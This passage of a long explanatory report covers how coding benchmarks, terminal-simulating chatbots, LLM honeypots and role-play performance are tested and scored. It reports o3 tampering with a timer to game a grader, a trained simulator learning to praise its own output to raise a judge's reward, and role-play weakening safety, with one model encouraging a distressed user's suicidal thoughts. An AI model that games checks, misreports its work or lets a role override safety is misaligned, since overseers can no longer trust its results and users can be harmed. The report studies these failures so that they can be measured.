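In its first paper, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at just under an hour and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to make the model fail. Much stronger models have come out since, and measuring their horizons requires many tasks that last days or weeks.

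The main criticism of METR's tasks is that they are too tidy. They are mostly self-contained and a program can score them, whereas a working programmer deals with vague requests, colleagues and years of accumulated code. METR replied that it had rated its tasks for this kind of messiness, and that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This defends the trend reasonably well but gives less support to the hours themselves, and METR's own study of rejected changes suggests that automatic scoring overstates what models can do. A 14-hour horizon is therefore a poor reason to give a model two days of an employee's work.

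### How a score goes wrong

Tests that cover too little let incorrect code pass. Suppose a program meant to count the primes below a limit wrongly includes the limit itself. It passes both of the tests described earlier, giving 4 for a limit of 10 and 168 for 1,000, because neither limit is prime. With a limit of 7, it would give 4 instead of 3. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI's automated review found that tests covering too little were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, while human engineers put the figure at 9.4%.

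Overly strict tests reject correct code, and this seems to be the more common fault. In 35.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One of them requires a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three. These percentages come from tasks that were hard for o3, so the rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower.

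Before adding a task to FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues try to make sure that bad solutions will fail and good ones will pass. The task's author writes a deliberately bad solution and tries to get it accepted, then writes a good but unusual one and checks that it passes. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but it isn't clear what improved. In one part of their announcement they describe the figure as a lower rate of wrongly accepted solutions, and in another as fewer errors of both kinds, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

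Models also exploit the grader. In June 2025 METR reported that o3 did so in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, such as by tampering with the timer when the task was to make a program faster. On a larger set of general software tasks the rate was below 1%. METR suggested this was because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. Hiding the tests therefore helps, though a model can still produce something that only looks finished. To catch buttons and menus that did nothing, the Alibaba researchers opened each modified application in a browser and had a separate system recheck apparent successes.

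A model's score also depends on the harness. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 had scored 2.7% on a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. The SWE-bench website's default results for Verified now use the same simple harness for every model, which makes the comparison fairer but may not show the best each model can do.

Strong models may depend on the harness less than GPT-4 did. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, the data company Snowflake tested coding agents on 65 changes its engineers had made, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 had similar pass rates in four harnesses, and the main difference was cost. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 passed more often in Snowflake's own harness than in Anthropic's, though Snowflake has an interest in that result.

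The amount of reasoning a tester pays for can matter even more. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher on that index at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, while the cost per task rose from about one dollar to ten. Coding makes up a quarter of the index.

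## Testing how well a chatbot simulates a computer

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the AI researcher Jonas Degrave told it to act as a Linux terminal and reply only with what the terminal would show. ChatGPT listed the contents of a home directory. Degrave created a file of jokes, and ChatGPT displayed them when he asked for the file. It printed the output of short programs, reported that the machine had no graphics card, and made up web pages for the addresses Degrave typed. At ChatGPT's own address, Degrave found an imaginary chatbot called Assistant and got it to imitate another terminal.

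The software developer Simon Willison (2022) called the results "surprisingly realistic". People were impressed because nobody had built a terminal simulator into ChatGPT. ChatGPT was only predicting text, yet it displayed a file that existed nowhere except earlier in the conversation.

One of Degrave's commands ran a very inefficient program that prints the first ten prime numbers. It took about 30 seconds on Degrave's own computer, but ChatGPT gave the right answer in about 10. ChatGPT couldn't run code in 2022, so its response time depended on how much text it had to write, not on how much work the program required. The first ten primes appear in so many documents that ChatGPT could predict them without calculating anything. A checksum, a short code computed from every character in a file, would have been a harder test, because a chatbot without tools will usually print a code of the right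 length with the wrong characters.

### The reply and the state

A computer's response to a command has two parts. It shows a reply, which may be blank, and its state may change. If s is the state before the command and a is the command (or any other action), then

reply = O(s, a) and new state = T(s, a),

where O and T are the rules the computer follows. A simulator has to predict both results. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, define the task this way, with an extra input for things outside the stored state, such as the time on the clock.

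Testers need to check the state separately because many commands print nothing when they succeed. In this example, the folder is empty at the start:

| Command | Real reply | Simulated reply | Real files afterwards | Simulated files afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create a.txt containing "milk" | (blank) | (blank) | a.txt: milk | a.txt: milk |
| 2. Create b.txt containing "eggs" | (blank) | (blank) | a.txt: milk; b.txt: eggs | a.txt: milk; b.txt: eggs |
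| 3. Move a.txt to b.txt | (blank) | (blank) | b.txt: milk | a.txt: milk; b.txt: milk |
| 4. Delete b.txt | (blank) | (blank) | none | a.txt: milk |
| 5. List the files | (blank) | a.txt | none | a.txt: milk |

At step 3 the real computer replaces the contents of b.txt and removes a.txt. The simulator copies a.txt instead of moving it, so a.txt stays. Four of the simulator's five replies are correct, but only two of its five states are. If the session had ended at step 4, a tester who read only the replies would have marked every one correct.

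A chatbot simulating a terminal doesn't normally store a list of files. The simulated computer's state is whatever the chatbot's later replies imply, so the tester has to ask questions that reveal it.

### How errors build up

If a simulator gets 95% of steps right and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 20 steps in a row right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To complete 20 steps without an error 90% of the time, it would need to be right on about 99.5% of steps.

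Real errors are probably not independent, since some sessions are harder than others. Suppose the simulator is always right in half of its sessions and right on 90% of steps in the rest. Its average is still 95%, but about 56% of its 20-step sessions will have no errors. A tester therefore can't predict how long a session will stay correct from the average accuracy per step alone. In sessions that do go wrong, one error often causes others, as the leftover a.txt did.

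### Predicting a single change

EnvSimBench makes the task easier by removing the need for memory. Liu and colleagues took 400 samples from 167 small simulated services, such as a system for managing investment funds. For each sample, they gave the model the complete state, the action and the code that carries it out. The model had to predict the reply and list every change to the state. They got the correct answers by running the code.

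The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models predicted the state correctly in 99% to 100% of samples where the action changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% of samples where it changed something. A program that always predicted "no change" would get 100% on the first group, so the low scores are more informative than the high ones. These errors hardly show in the replies. On samples where something changed, GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply 82% of the time but the right state only 21% of the time.

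The models did worst when an action changed several unrelated things. They predicted the state correctly in 36% to 72% of samples when the action made one change, and in at most 4% when it made five. But most of the models could simulate blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, because all ten changes follow the same pattern.

In one sample, a user enters a one-time login code and the service updates five stored facts. Six of the seven models gave the right reply, but none predicted the right state. Qwen3.5 came closest, identifying all five facts, but its time for the check was off by 34 seconds. No model could have predicted that time, because it came from the clock when the code ran.

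This makes the scoring somewhat unfair, but it doesn't explain most of the failures. On samples with at least three changes, such unpredictable values appear in about a quarter of the failures. Leaving out the samples with these values raises GPT-5.4's score only from 19% to about 25%. Other mistakes don't involve unpredictable values. In one sample, the state given to DeepSeek-V3.2 listed a task as in progress, and the action was to mark it as completed. The model replied that the task was already completed. Liu and colleagues think its general knowledge of task-management software probably overrode the facts in the prompt.

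Letting the models reason in writing before they answered helped only a little. With reasoning, they predicted the state correctly in 19% to 25% of the samples where something changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 23%.

The benchmark has only four to six samples for several of the larger numbers of changes, so one answer can move a score by 17 to 25 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also made a larger set of 1,300 samples, with 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12. On this set, the models predicted the state correctly in 53% to 81% of samples with one change, 22% to 39% with two and 1% to 6% with five. The small groups therefore don't explain the sharp drop in accuracy. Developers have released much stronger models since this test, and these may do better.

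### Decoy computers

Security teams sometimes set up a decoy computer, or honeypot, to watch what intruders do after breaking in. Cowrie, a common honeypot program, imitates a terminal with scripted replies and supports a limited range of commands. A language model can attempt a reply to any command, which might keep an intruder busy for longer. Researchers were exploring this use of language models by early 2023, soon after Degrave's demonstration.

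*ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how convincing such decoys are. The researchers wrote 1,032 sessions, each with three commands an intruder might use to look around, and ran them on a real Linux machine. In one session, the commands look up a wireless card's network addresses, then its settings, then its driver. The researchers gave the same commands to Cowrie and to 23 language-model set-ups. They used a model to judge whether each reply matched the real machine's in meaning, type of information and form (authenticity), and whether all three replies in a session agreed (consistency).

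GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash tied for the highest average authenticity, at 0.30, so even their replies failed to match the real machine's about 70% of the time. Cowrie scored 0.17. The language models scored between 0.07 and 0.21 on consistency, while Cowrie scored 0.45. Low consistency is a serious weakness in a decoy, since an intruder who notices one contradiction may realise the machine is fake.

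Cowrie is consistent but gives an intruder little useful information. The judge also rated how useful each session would be to an intruder, from 0 to 5, and Cowrie scored 0.66, compared with 3.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A decoy that reveals little has less to contradict, which may also explain why the most consistent language model was SecGPT-1.5B, a small model that scored only 0.12 for authenticity and 1.20 for usefulness. A team that wants to avoid detection might still prefer Cowrie, while a team that wants to see what an intruder does with detailed information has more reason to try a language model.

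The language models could probably do better than these scores suggest. They all received the same prompt, and none had a stored record of the imaginary machine's state. They also had no information about the particular machine they were compared with, so a believable reply could still fail to match. The researchers fixed all three commands in advance, so if a model's first reply invented one network card, the next command might still refer to another. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models could achieve with other prompts or a way of maintaining state.

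### Whether success carries over

Some errors in a simulation don't matter. If a simulated online shop shows the wrong advertisement, a customer may still find the right product. This is important to developers who train AI agents in simulators. Agents are systems that take a series of actions to reach a goal, and developers need to know whether an agent that succeeds in the simulation would also succeed in the real environment.

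Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measure this with a consistency ratio. An agent first attempts a set of tasks in the real environment, then attempts the same tasks in the simulation. The researchers replay the actions it took in the simulation in the real environment and calculate

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate in the real environment.

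If the agent solves 80% of the tasks in the real environment and its replayed actions solve 60%, the ratio is 0.75.

Li and colleagues trained small open-weight models to simulate several text environments. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, had average ratios of 0.96 for a game about household chores, 0.91 for a science laboratory, 0.92 for a text adventure and 0.67 for an online shop. It predicted the shop's next page exactly 79% of the time. If its errors were independent, only about 9% of ten-step shopping sessions would have no errors. The ratio of 0.67 therefore suggests that many errors made no difference to the customer. The shop was hardest to simulate because its search results are so varied. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

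How much a page differs from the real one is a poor guide to whether the difference matters. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed only the product a customer needed from a shop page. The altered page still scored 0.97 out of 1 on a common measure of text similarity. When they removed irrelevant content instead, the page scored only 0.86, although the customer could still take the right action.

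The consistency ratio can also mislead. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 50 out of 100 in the real environment, and its replayed actions solve tasks 26 to 75. The ratio is 1, even though the replayed actions fail on half the tasks the agent solved in the real environment. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the replayed actions solve more tasks than the agent did in the real environment. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer a pairwise version, the share of tasks solved in the real environment that the replayed actions also solve. It is 0.5 in the example above.

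*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports an extreme case of success in a simulation that didn't carry over to the real environment. An agent solved 93% of the tasks in the household game, and 97% when a language model simulated the game from a prompt. But when replayed in the real game, the agent's actions from the simulation solved only 3% of the tasks, a consistency ratio of 0.032.

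In one of these sessions, the agent used "put" to place an object, but the real game only accepts "move" for this. The simulator reported that the command had worked, and its later replies were consistent with that mistake, so the agent finished a task it would have failed in the real game. This one error may account for much of the gap, because most tasks in the game involve putting an object somewhere. The gap was smaller in the science laboratory, where the ratio was 0.53.

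Long and colleagues then built a simulator called Trace2Env, which needs no extra training. It keeps an explicit record of the current state and earlier turns, and it can use a "worldbook" of rules and examples taken from recordings of the real environment. The language model proposes a reply and changes, and ordinary software checks the changes before saving them. In the household game, the agent solved fewer tasks inside this simulation (88%), but 85% succeeded on replay, which raised the ratio to 0.914. A higher success rate inside a simulation can therefore mean that the simulation is worse.

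### What training adds

A developer can also train a model specifically to simulate computers. Alibaba's Qwen Team did this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), using more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phones. The model first learned to continue the recordings, then to reason about what would happen next. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to reward predictions close to the real output.

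The team tested its models on 2,170 real interactions. A judge model compared each prediction with the real output and scored it on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, for a total score out of 100. Training raised the smaller model's overall score from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger model's from 54.7 to 58.7. On terminals alone, the smaller model gained 7.8 points and the larger model gained 2.4. After training, the larger model scored slightly higher overall than GPT-5.4, which scored 58.3. On terminals, however, it scored 57.7, below the 59.2 that Claude Opus 4.8 scored without this training.

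Training helped the smaller model a lot, but a model that is already strong may gain more from stored state and examples. On the same terminal test, Long and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 55.8 to 65.4 with Trace2Env. Keeping a record of the state without the worldbook raised it only to 60.1, so the worldbook's knowledge of how the real environment behaves also mattered. The benefit depends on the model, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained only 3.5 points from the full system.

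The Qwen Team also found a sensible way to handle details that no simulator can predict. Its judge requires an exact match for anything that follows from the commands, such as the result of a calculation or the contents of a file created during the session. For details of the machine that the simulator couldn't know, such as the exact version of a preinstalled program, a plausible answer is enough. A timestamp or process number only needs the right format and a reasonable value. Under these rules, the login prediction that was 34 seconds off would probably have passed.

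A judge's scores can still become unreliable if developers train a model on them. During reinforcement learning, the model began to praise its own work in the simulated output, for example by stating that every field was correct, because this raised its score. The team based part of the reward on automatic checks so that self-praise would raise it less.

### Running a test

A tester should first record the state of a real computer in a sandbox, including its files, installed programs and running services. The chatbot should get a description of that state, or it will lose marks for missing details it was never given. The tester can then give both the same commands and score the chatbot's replies against the computer's, with rules like the Qwen Team's.

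The simulated computer's state should be scored separately. At several points in the session, the tester can copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the chatbot to list the files, show their contents and report what is running. Using a copy prevents these questions from reminding the chatbot of facts in the original session. The results should also include the score of a program that always predicts no change, so readers can see how much the chatbot improves on it.

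Sessions should be long enough for errors to matter, perhaps 5, 20 and 50 commands. For each length, the tester can report the share of sessions without errors and the step at which the first error usually appears. With 100 sessions, a result of 36% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The commands should include:

- files that the user moves, overwrites or deletes and asks about much later
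- invalid commands, which a simulator may wrongly accept
- unusual but valid commands, which it may wrongly reject
- calculations whose answers are unlikely to be in the training data

If an agent will use the simulator, the tester should also replay its actions on the real computer and report the pairwise consistency ratio.

Most everyday requests require none of this. If the user needs to know what a script prints or whether a repair works, the chatbot should run the program in a sandbox. If the user wants an imaginary computer that stays consistent, ordinary software can store the files while the chatbot writes the replies.

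A simulation is more useful when the real system is unavailable, when experimenting on it would be dangerous, or when the user needs conditions that are hard to arrange. For example, the Qwen Team could instruct its simulator to run out of disk space halfway through an installation. The team also trained an agent with a simulated search engine that deliberately left full answers out of its results. On a test of real web searches, this agent scored 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine.

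In either case, the chatbot should make clear whether anything really ran, so that users know whether they can rely on the output. The difference also matters for safety, because people can use a simulated terminal to disguise a harmful request, and a model can treat a real system as a simulated one.

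## Testing role-play

Testers can compare a chatbot's imitation of a computer terminal with a real one, but they have no real person to compare with a fictional sea captain. Some characters come from a novel that testers can check the performance against, while others have only a paragraph of description. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as a good performance before they can score one.

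### The assistant as a character

The influential paper *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, Nature, 2023) treats everything a chatbot writes as role-play. A developer can turn a model that has only learned to predict text into a chatbot by putting a short script before the user's first message. The script describes a helpful AI assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the model continues it with whatever such a character would probably say. If the conversation turns into a love story, the most likely continuation may be the words of a rejected lover. This would explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user in February 2023 that it loved him.

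A chatbot playing a role doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object can give answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that also fits. Similarly, a chatbot playing a captain who hasn't mentioned his family may give him a wife in one version of the next reply and make him a widower in another. Testers should therefore run each scene several times.

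Shanahan and colleagues argued that, before fine-tuning, a language model has no true voice behind the characters it plays. They said it was unclear how fine-tuning affects this account.

Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), have since extended the account to trained assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that models trained to write insecure code sometimes express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This makes sense if training changes the Assistant's character, because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. The researchers are unsure whether the Assistant's character explains all of a model's behaviour.

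Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant, the models' ordinary persona, inside three open-weight models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles and recorded the numbers it computed as it wrote. The roles differed mainly along a range from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to consultants and reviewers, and the Assistant was close to the consultants' end. The researchers called the direction from the average role to this persona the Assistant Axis. When they pushed models that hadn't yet been fine-tuned towards the Assistant end, those models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants. This supports the idea that developers build the Assistant out of characters the model has already learned.

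The philosopher David Chalmers takes a different view from Shanahan and colleagues, who think it makes little sense to speak literally of a chatbot's beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that users talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are each tied to the memory of a conversation. A tester can leave this question open, since both sides would expect the captain to remember his brother's name.

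### Persona drift

A chatbot can move away from its usual persona during a conversation even when no one asks it to role-play. Researchers call this persona drift. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The chatbots stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

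The drift seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on the length of the conversation. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Testers who only lengthen conversations may therefore miss drift that one emotional message would cause.

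A role-play tester also has to watch for drift in the other direction, when the captain starts to sound like an assistant.

### Five parts of a performance

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) lists qualities that role-play benchmarks commonly measure: fidelity to the character, personality, knowledge, style and keeping up the role over a conversation. For a practical test, it helps to separate what the character should and shouldn't know. Suppose the chatbot's instructions describe a merchant captain in 1750 who is greedy and short-tempered but devoted to his younger brother, the first mate.

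| Part | Sample test item | Good reply | Poor reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge he should have | "How do you find our latitude?" | He measures the height of the sun at noon | He has no idea |
| Knowledge he should lack | "What do you think of the American Declaration of Independence?" | He has never heard of it | He explains that it dates from 1776 |
| Manner of speech | "Tell the new boy to scrub the deck." | A curt order | A friendly list of cleaning tips |
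| Consistent choices | "Your brother is overboard, but if we turn back we'll lose the cargo." | He turns back, cursing the cost | He sails on |
| Staying in character | In message 3 he mentions losing two fingers in Lisbon. In message 40 the user asks about his hand. | The same story | A new story, or an offer of further assistance |

To answer the second item well, a model has to hide something it knows. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) point out in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882, for example, denies all knowledge of DNA.

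Separate scores are useful because a model can do well on one part and badly on another. *PersonaArena* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, InCharacter, which interviewed models as they played characters and found that copying a character's way of speaking wasn't enough to reproduce the character's personality.

### Three benchmarks

*CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects conversations from 771 well-known novels, involving 17,966 characters. Its test uses 200 conversations from the last tenth of the books. The model under test plays every character in the scene, while other models choose who speaks next and describe the surroundings. A model judge then compares the new scene with the original, lists the new scene's flaws and rates the severity of each from 1 to 5.

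The judge does this for four qualities: how human the characters seem, how faithful they are to the book, how well the story develops, and how closely it follows the original. For each quality,

score = 100 − 5 × total severity + 1.5 × number of messages.

A 16-message scene with a total severity of 12 scores 100 − 60 + 24 = 64. GPT-4o had the highest average in the original comparison, just under 60. CoSER-70B, a model the researchers trained on the novels, scored 59.

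These models are old, but researchers still use the test. *ACTOR* (2026) describes a scene in which a small model had a character address himself by name, then had two characters perform almost the same handshake instead of discussing the dome they were meant to design. CoSER detects failures like these well. It is less suited to judging improvisation, because a scene can lose points for departing from the novel even if it is good. Famous novels are also likely to be in a model's training data.

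*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used CoSER's material to test whether chatbots can play villains. The test has 800 characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* is a paragon, and the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon is a villain. The average score across models was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The Chinese model GLM-4.6 had the best villain score, 2.96. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48 and ranked 16th of 18.

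In one scene, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with threats and shoving. Yi and colleagues think safety training is the main cause of such failures, because it discourages deceit and manipulation.

That is plausible, but the results only partly support it. Qwen3-Max came last, below every Claude model, although the paper singles out the Claude family for strong safety training. Characters with negative traits lost more points on average than those with positive ones, but loyal paragons had a higher average penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33). Safety training would hardly discourage loyalty, so some of the difficulty may come from playing complicated people, whether good or bad.

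*ANIMASK* is a newer benchmark that separates the character's influence from the model's own habits. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories and scripts partway through and had six models continue them by playing the characters. Twenty of the stories came out in 2026, so models are less likely to have memorised them. At each of 3,846 decisions, the researchers also removed the character's personality and motives from the prompt, kept the facts of the situation, and recorded what the model did instead.

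The researchers interviewed the characters at five points in each story, asking about their knowledge, relationships and traits. Each question had two wordings, and the model answered in a separate copy of the story so that the interview couldn't affect what happened next. The models did very well by this measure. Average scores for these qualities ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100, and the median character didn't drift at all.

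The decisions were less impressive. In about three-quarters of them, the model without the personality already chose something the character would accept. Adding the personality changed fewer than one decision in five. When the model and the character conflicted, the model was usually more cautious. Only seven of the 240 continuations ended with a goal achieved. The most common ending was a standstill, in which the characters kept their goals, avoided irreversible moves and waited.

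A chatbot playing a character can describe that character perfectly in an interview and still act like a careful assistant. Tests of whether its choices fit the character should therefore call for something the model wouldn't do by default. A captain who is kind to his crew would be a poor test, because a chatbot with no instructions would probably be kind to them too.

### Human judges and model judges

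People can judge a performance directly, but it takes a long time. In the CoSER study, an annotator needed about 15 minutes to read one scene's background and score seven models' versions of the scene. At that rate, scoring all 200 scenes once would take 50 hours.

Model judges are much faster, but they have biases of their own. Three annotators each scored 20 of 60 sampled CoSER scenes on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave CoSER-70B an average of 6.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.2 and GPT-4o 5.0. GPT-4o, the judge in the main test, ranked itself first. Wang, Wang and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own writing.

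They also measured how often different judges' preferences between models matched the annotators'. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 68.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 77.5%. If guessing would give 50%, GPT-4o was only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. BLEU, which simply counts the words and phrases a scene shares with the original, did better than GPT-4o, at 75.3%. This is surprising, since there are many good ways to write a scene, but it may be because the annotators could also see the original.

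Length can bias scores in either direction. Judges who give an overall mark often prefer longer answers, which seem more thorough. Those who count flaws tend to penalise longer scenes, because they contain more chances to make a mistake. CoSER's bonus of 1.5 points per message is meant to offset this penalty, and without it GPT-4o's agreement with people fell to 64.5%.

A correction for scene length can also be too large. In the villain study, a character starts with 5 points, loses half the total severity of its flaws plus a tenth of the worst flaw's severity, and gains 0.15 points per turn. A single flaw of severity 3 therefore costs 1.8 points, which twelve extra turns would cancel. A tester should check whether a model's rank changes when all the scenes are the same length.

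Some tests don't use judges. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes one called TwinVoice, in which the model is given a person's history and has to pick which of four replies that person would write. A computer can mark the answers, but recognising a good reply is easier than writing one.

### Agreement beyond chance

High agreement between judges can be misleading when nearly all the replies deserve the same mark. Suppose a person and a model judge each label 100 replies as in or out of character:

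| | Model judge: in character | Model judge: out of character |
|---|---|---|
| Person: in character | 91 | 4 |
| Person: out of character | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 replies, which sounds excellent. But the person found five lapses, and the model judge caught only one of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, then

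kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Each judge labelled 95% of the replies as in character. If both had assigned labels at random at that rate, they would have agreed on "in character" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and on "out of character" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so e, the agreement expected by chance, is 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A program that labelled every reply "in character" would agree with the person 95% of the time, more often than the model judge did, but its kappa would be 0.

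The same raw agreement can be much stronger evidence when the labels are more balanced. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues report that their judge of harmful replies agreed with a person on 91.6% of 200 samples, but do not report kappa. If the judge and the person had each labelled three-quarters of the replies harmful, chance agreement would be 62.5% and kappa about 0.78.

Such omissions are common. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate particular problems, so the share across the field may differ. Ordinary kappa suits only tests in which the same two judges sort every item into categories. It also treats a disagreement between severity scores of 1 and 2 as equal to one between 1 and 5. For ordered scores like these, Caban recommends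 a weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works with more than two judges and with missing ratings.

### A good villain and a good assistant

Suppose the user plays a passenger and asks the chatbot, playing a villainous captain, whether his leaking ship is safe. The chatbot has to lie to be a convincing villain, even though a good assistant would normally tell the truth. A judge applying a general rule that rewards honesty would therefore give the better performance a lower score.

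Here the villain's answer is harmless because the passenger is fictional and the user knows about the leak. A similar answer could do harm if the user stopped playing and asked the captain which medicine to take for a real fever. The tester should therefore score whether the reply suits the character separately from whether it could mislead or harm someone outside the story. For example, a captain's threat to poison his rival can frighten the reader without including a recipe that works.

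Averaging the fidelity and safety scores would hide the conflict between them. A model that refuses to play any villain might get 0 for fidelity and 100 for safety, and a model that plays every villain without limits might get the reverse, but both would average 50. When a scene can't satisfy both aims, the tester should decide beforehand to put safety first and leave that scene out of the fidelity score.

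Staying in character needs the same exception. A model should drop the character if a real user seems to be in danger, so a test shouldn't reward it for never doing so. In one of Lu, Gallagher and colleagues' conversations, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its usual persona while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

### Role-play and safety training

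Playing a role can weaken safety behaviour even without further training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B a role, asked it an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The model gave harmful replies more often when its first answer was further from the Assistant's end of the axis, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered, as demons gave more harmful replies than angels even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

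Training a model to play a character can change the model more deeply than asking it to play one. Sturgeon and colleagues studied statements that historical figures believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". They used a probe, a small program that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

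Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. A more intensive method, which also trained the model on the character's values and on descriptions of itself as the character, raised them by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time when challenged. For comparison, training that made the model broadly malicious raised falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28.

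These results suggest that light training in a voice is fairly superficial, while intensive training can change how the model behaves when somebody questions it. They don't measure how often a model trained to play villains would give harmful help in its ordinary voice, which a developer would need to know before releasing such a model.

One way to reduce the risk is to make clear during training that the model is acting. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. In the insecure-code experiments, models didn't become broadly malicious if the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, a method called inoculation prompting. A developer could apply it to role-play by pairing each villain's lines with a prompt that asks for a villain, though the code experiments don't show how well this would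 work.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues propose a different method, activation capping, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. If h is that activity at one layer of the model, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis and τ is a minimum value, the software replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along the axis. If that value is 3 and the minimum is 5, the software adds 2v and brings it up to 5. If it is already 7, nothing changes.

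On prompts that used a character to obtain harmful help, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of these tests measured role-play. Capping might well make a model worse at it, since the same axis affects how readily the model takes on a character. The minimum also has to suit the language, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that values set using English don't transfer to other languages.

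### Simulated people

Researchers also use role-play to replace human participants. A model may play a customer in a test of a shopping assistant, or a thousand voters in a survey. The results have to match what real people would do, so a believable character isn't enough.

The evidence on simulated customers is discouraging. Caban describes a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with real participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks for an online shop. The AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

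Simulated users predicted the agent's performance less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, and the agent also served the first group less well. A company that tested only with simulated customers could miss both problems.

The same concern applies to the persona-drift experiment, in which models played all the users. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues repeated it with three different models as the user and had a person check that the conversations seemed natural. This makes it less likely that one model's habits caused the drift, but habits that all three share could still have affected it.

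A simulated survey can match the average of real answers and still miss how much people disagree. If half of real respondents rate a policy 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, a simulation in which everyone rates it 3 has the same average but shows no disagreement. *ANIMASK* gives some reason to expect such errors, since characters with very different personalities often made the same cautious choices. Before relying on simulated respondents, a researcher should put some of the questions to real people and compare the full spread of answers, separately for each group the survey is meant to describe.

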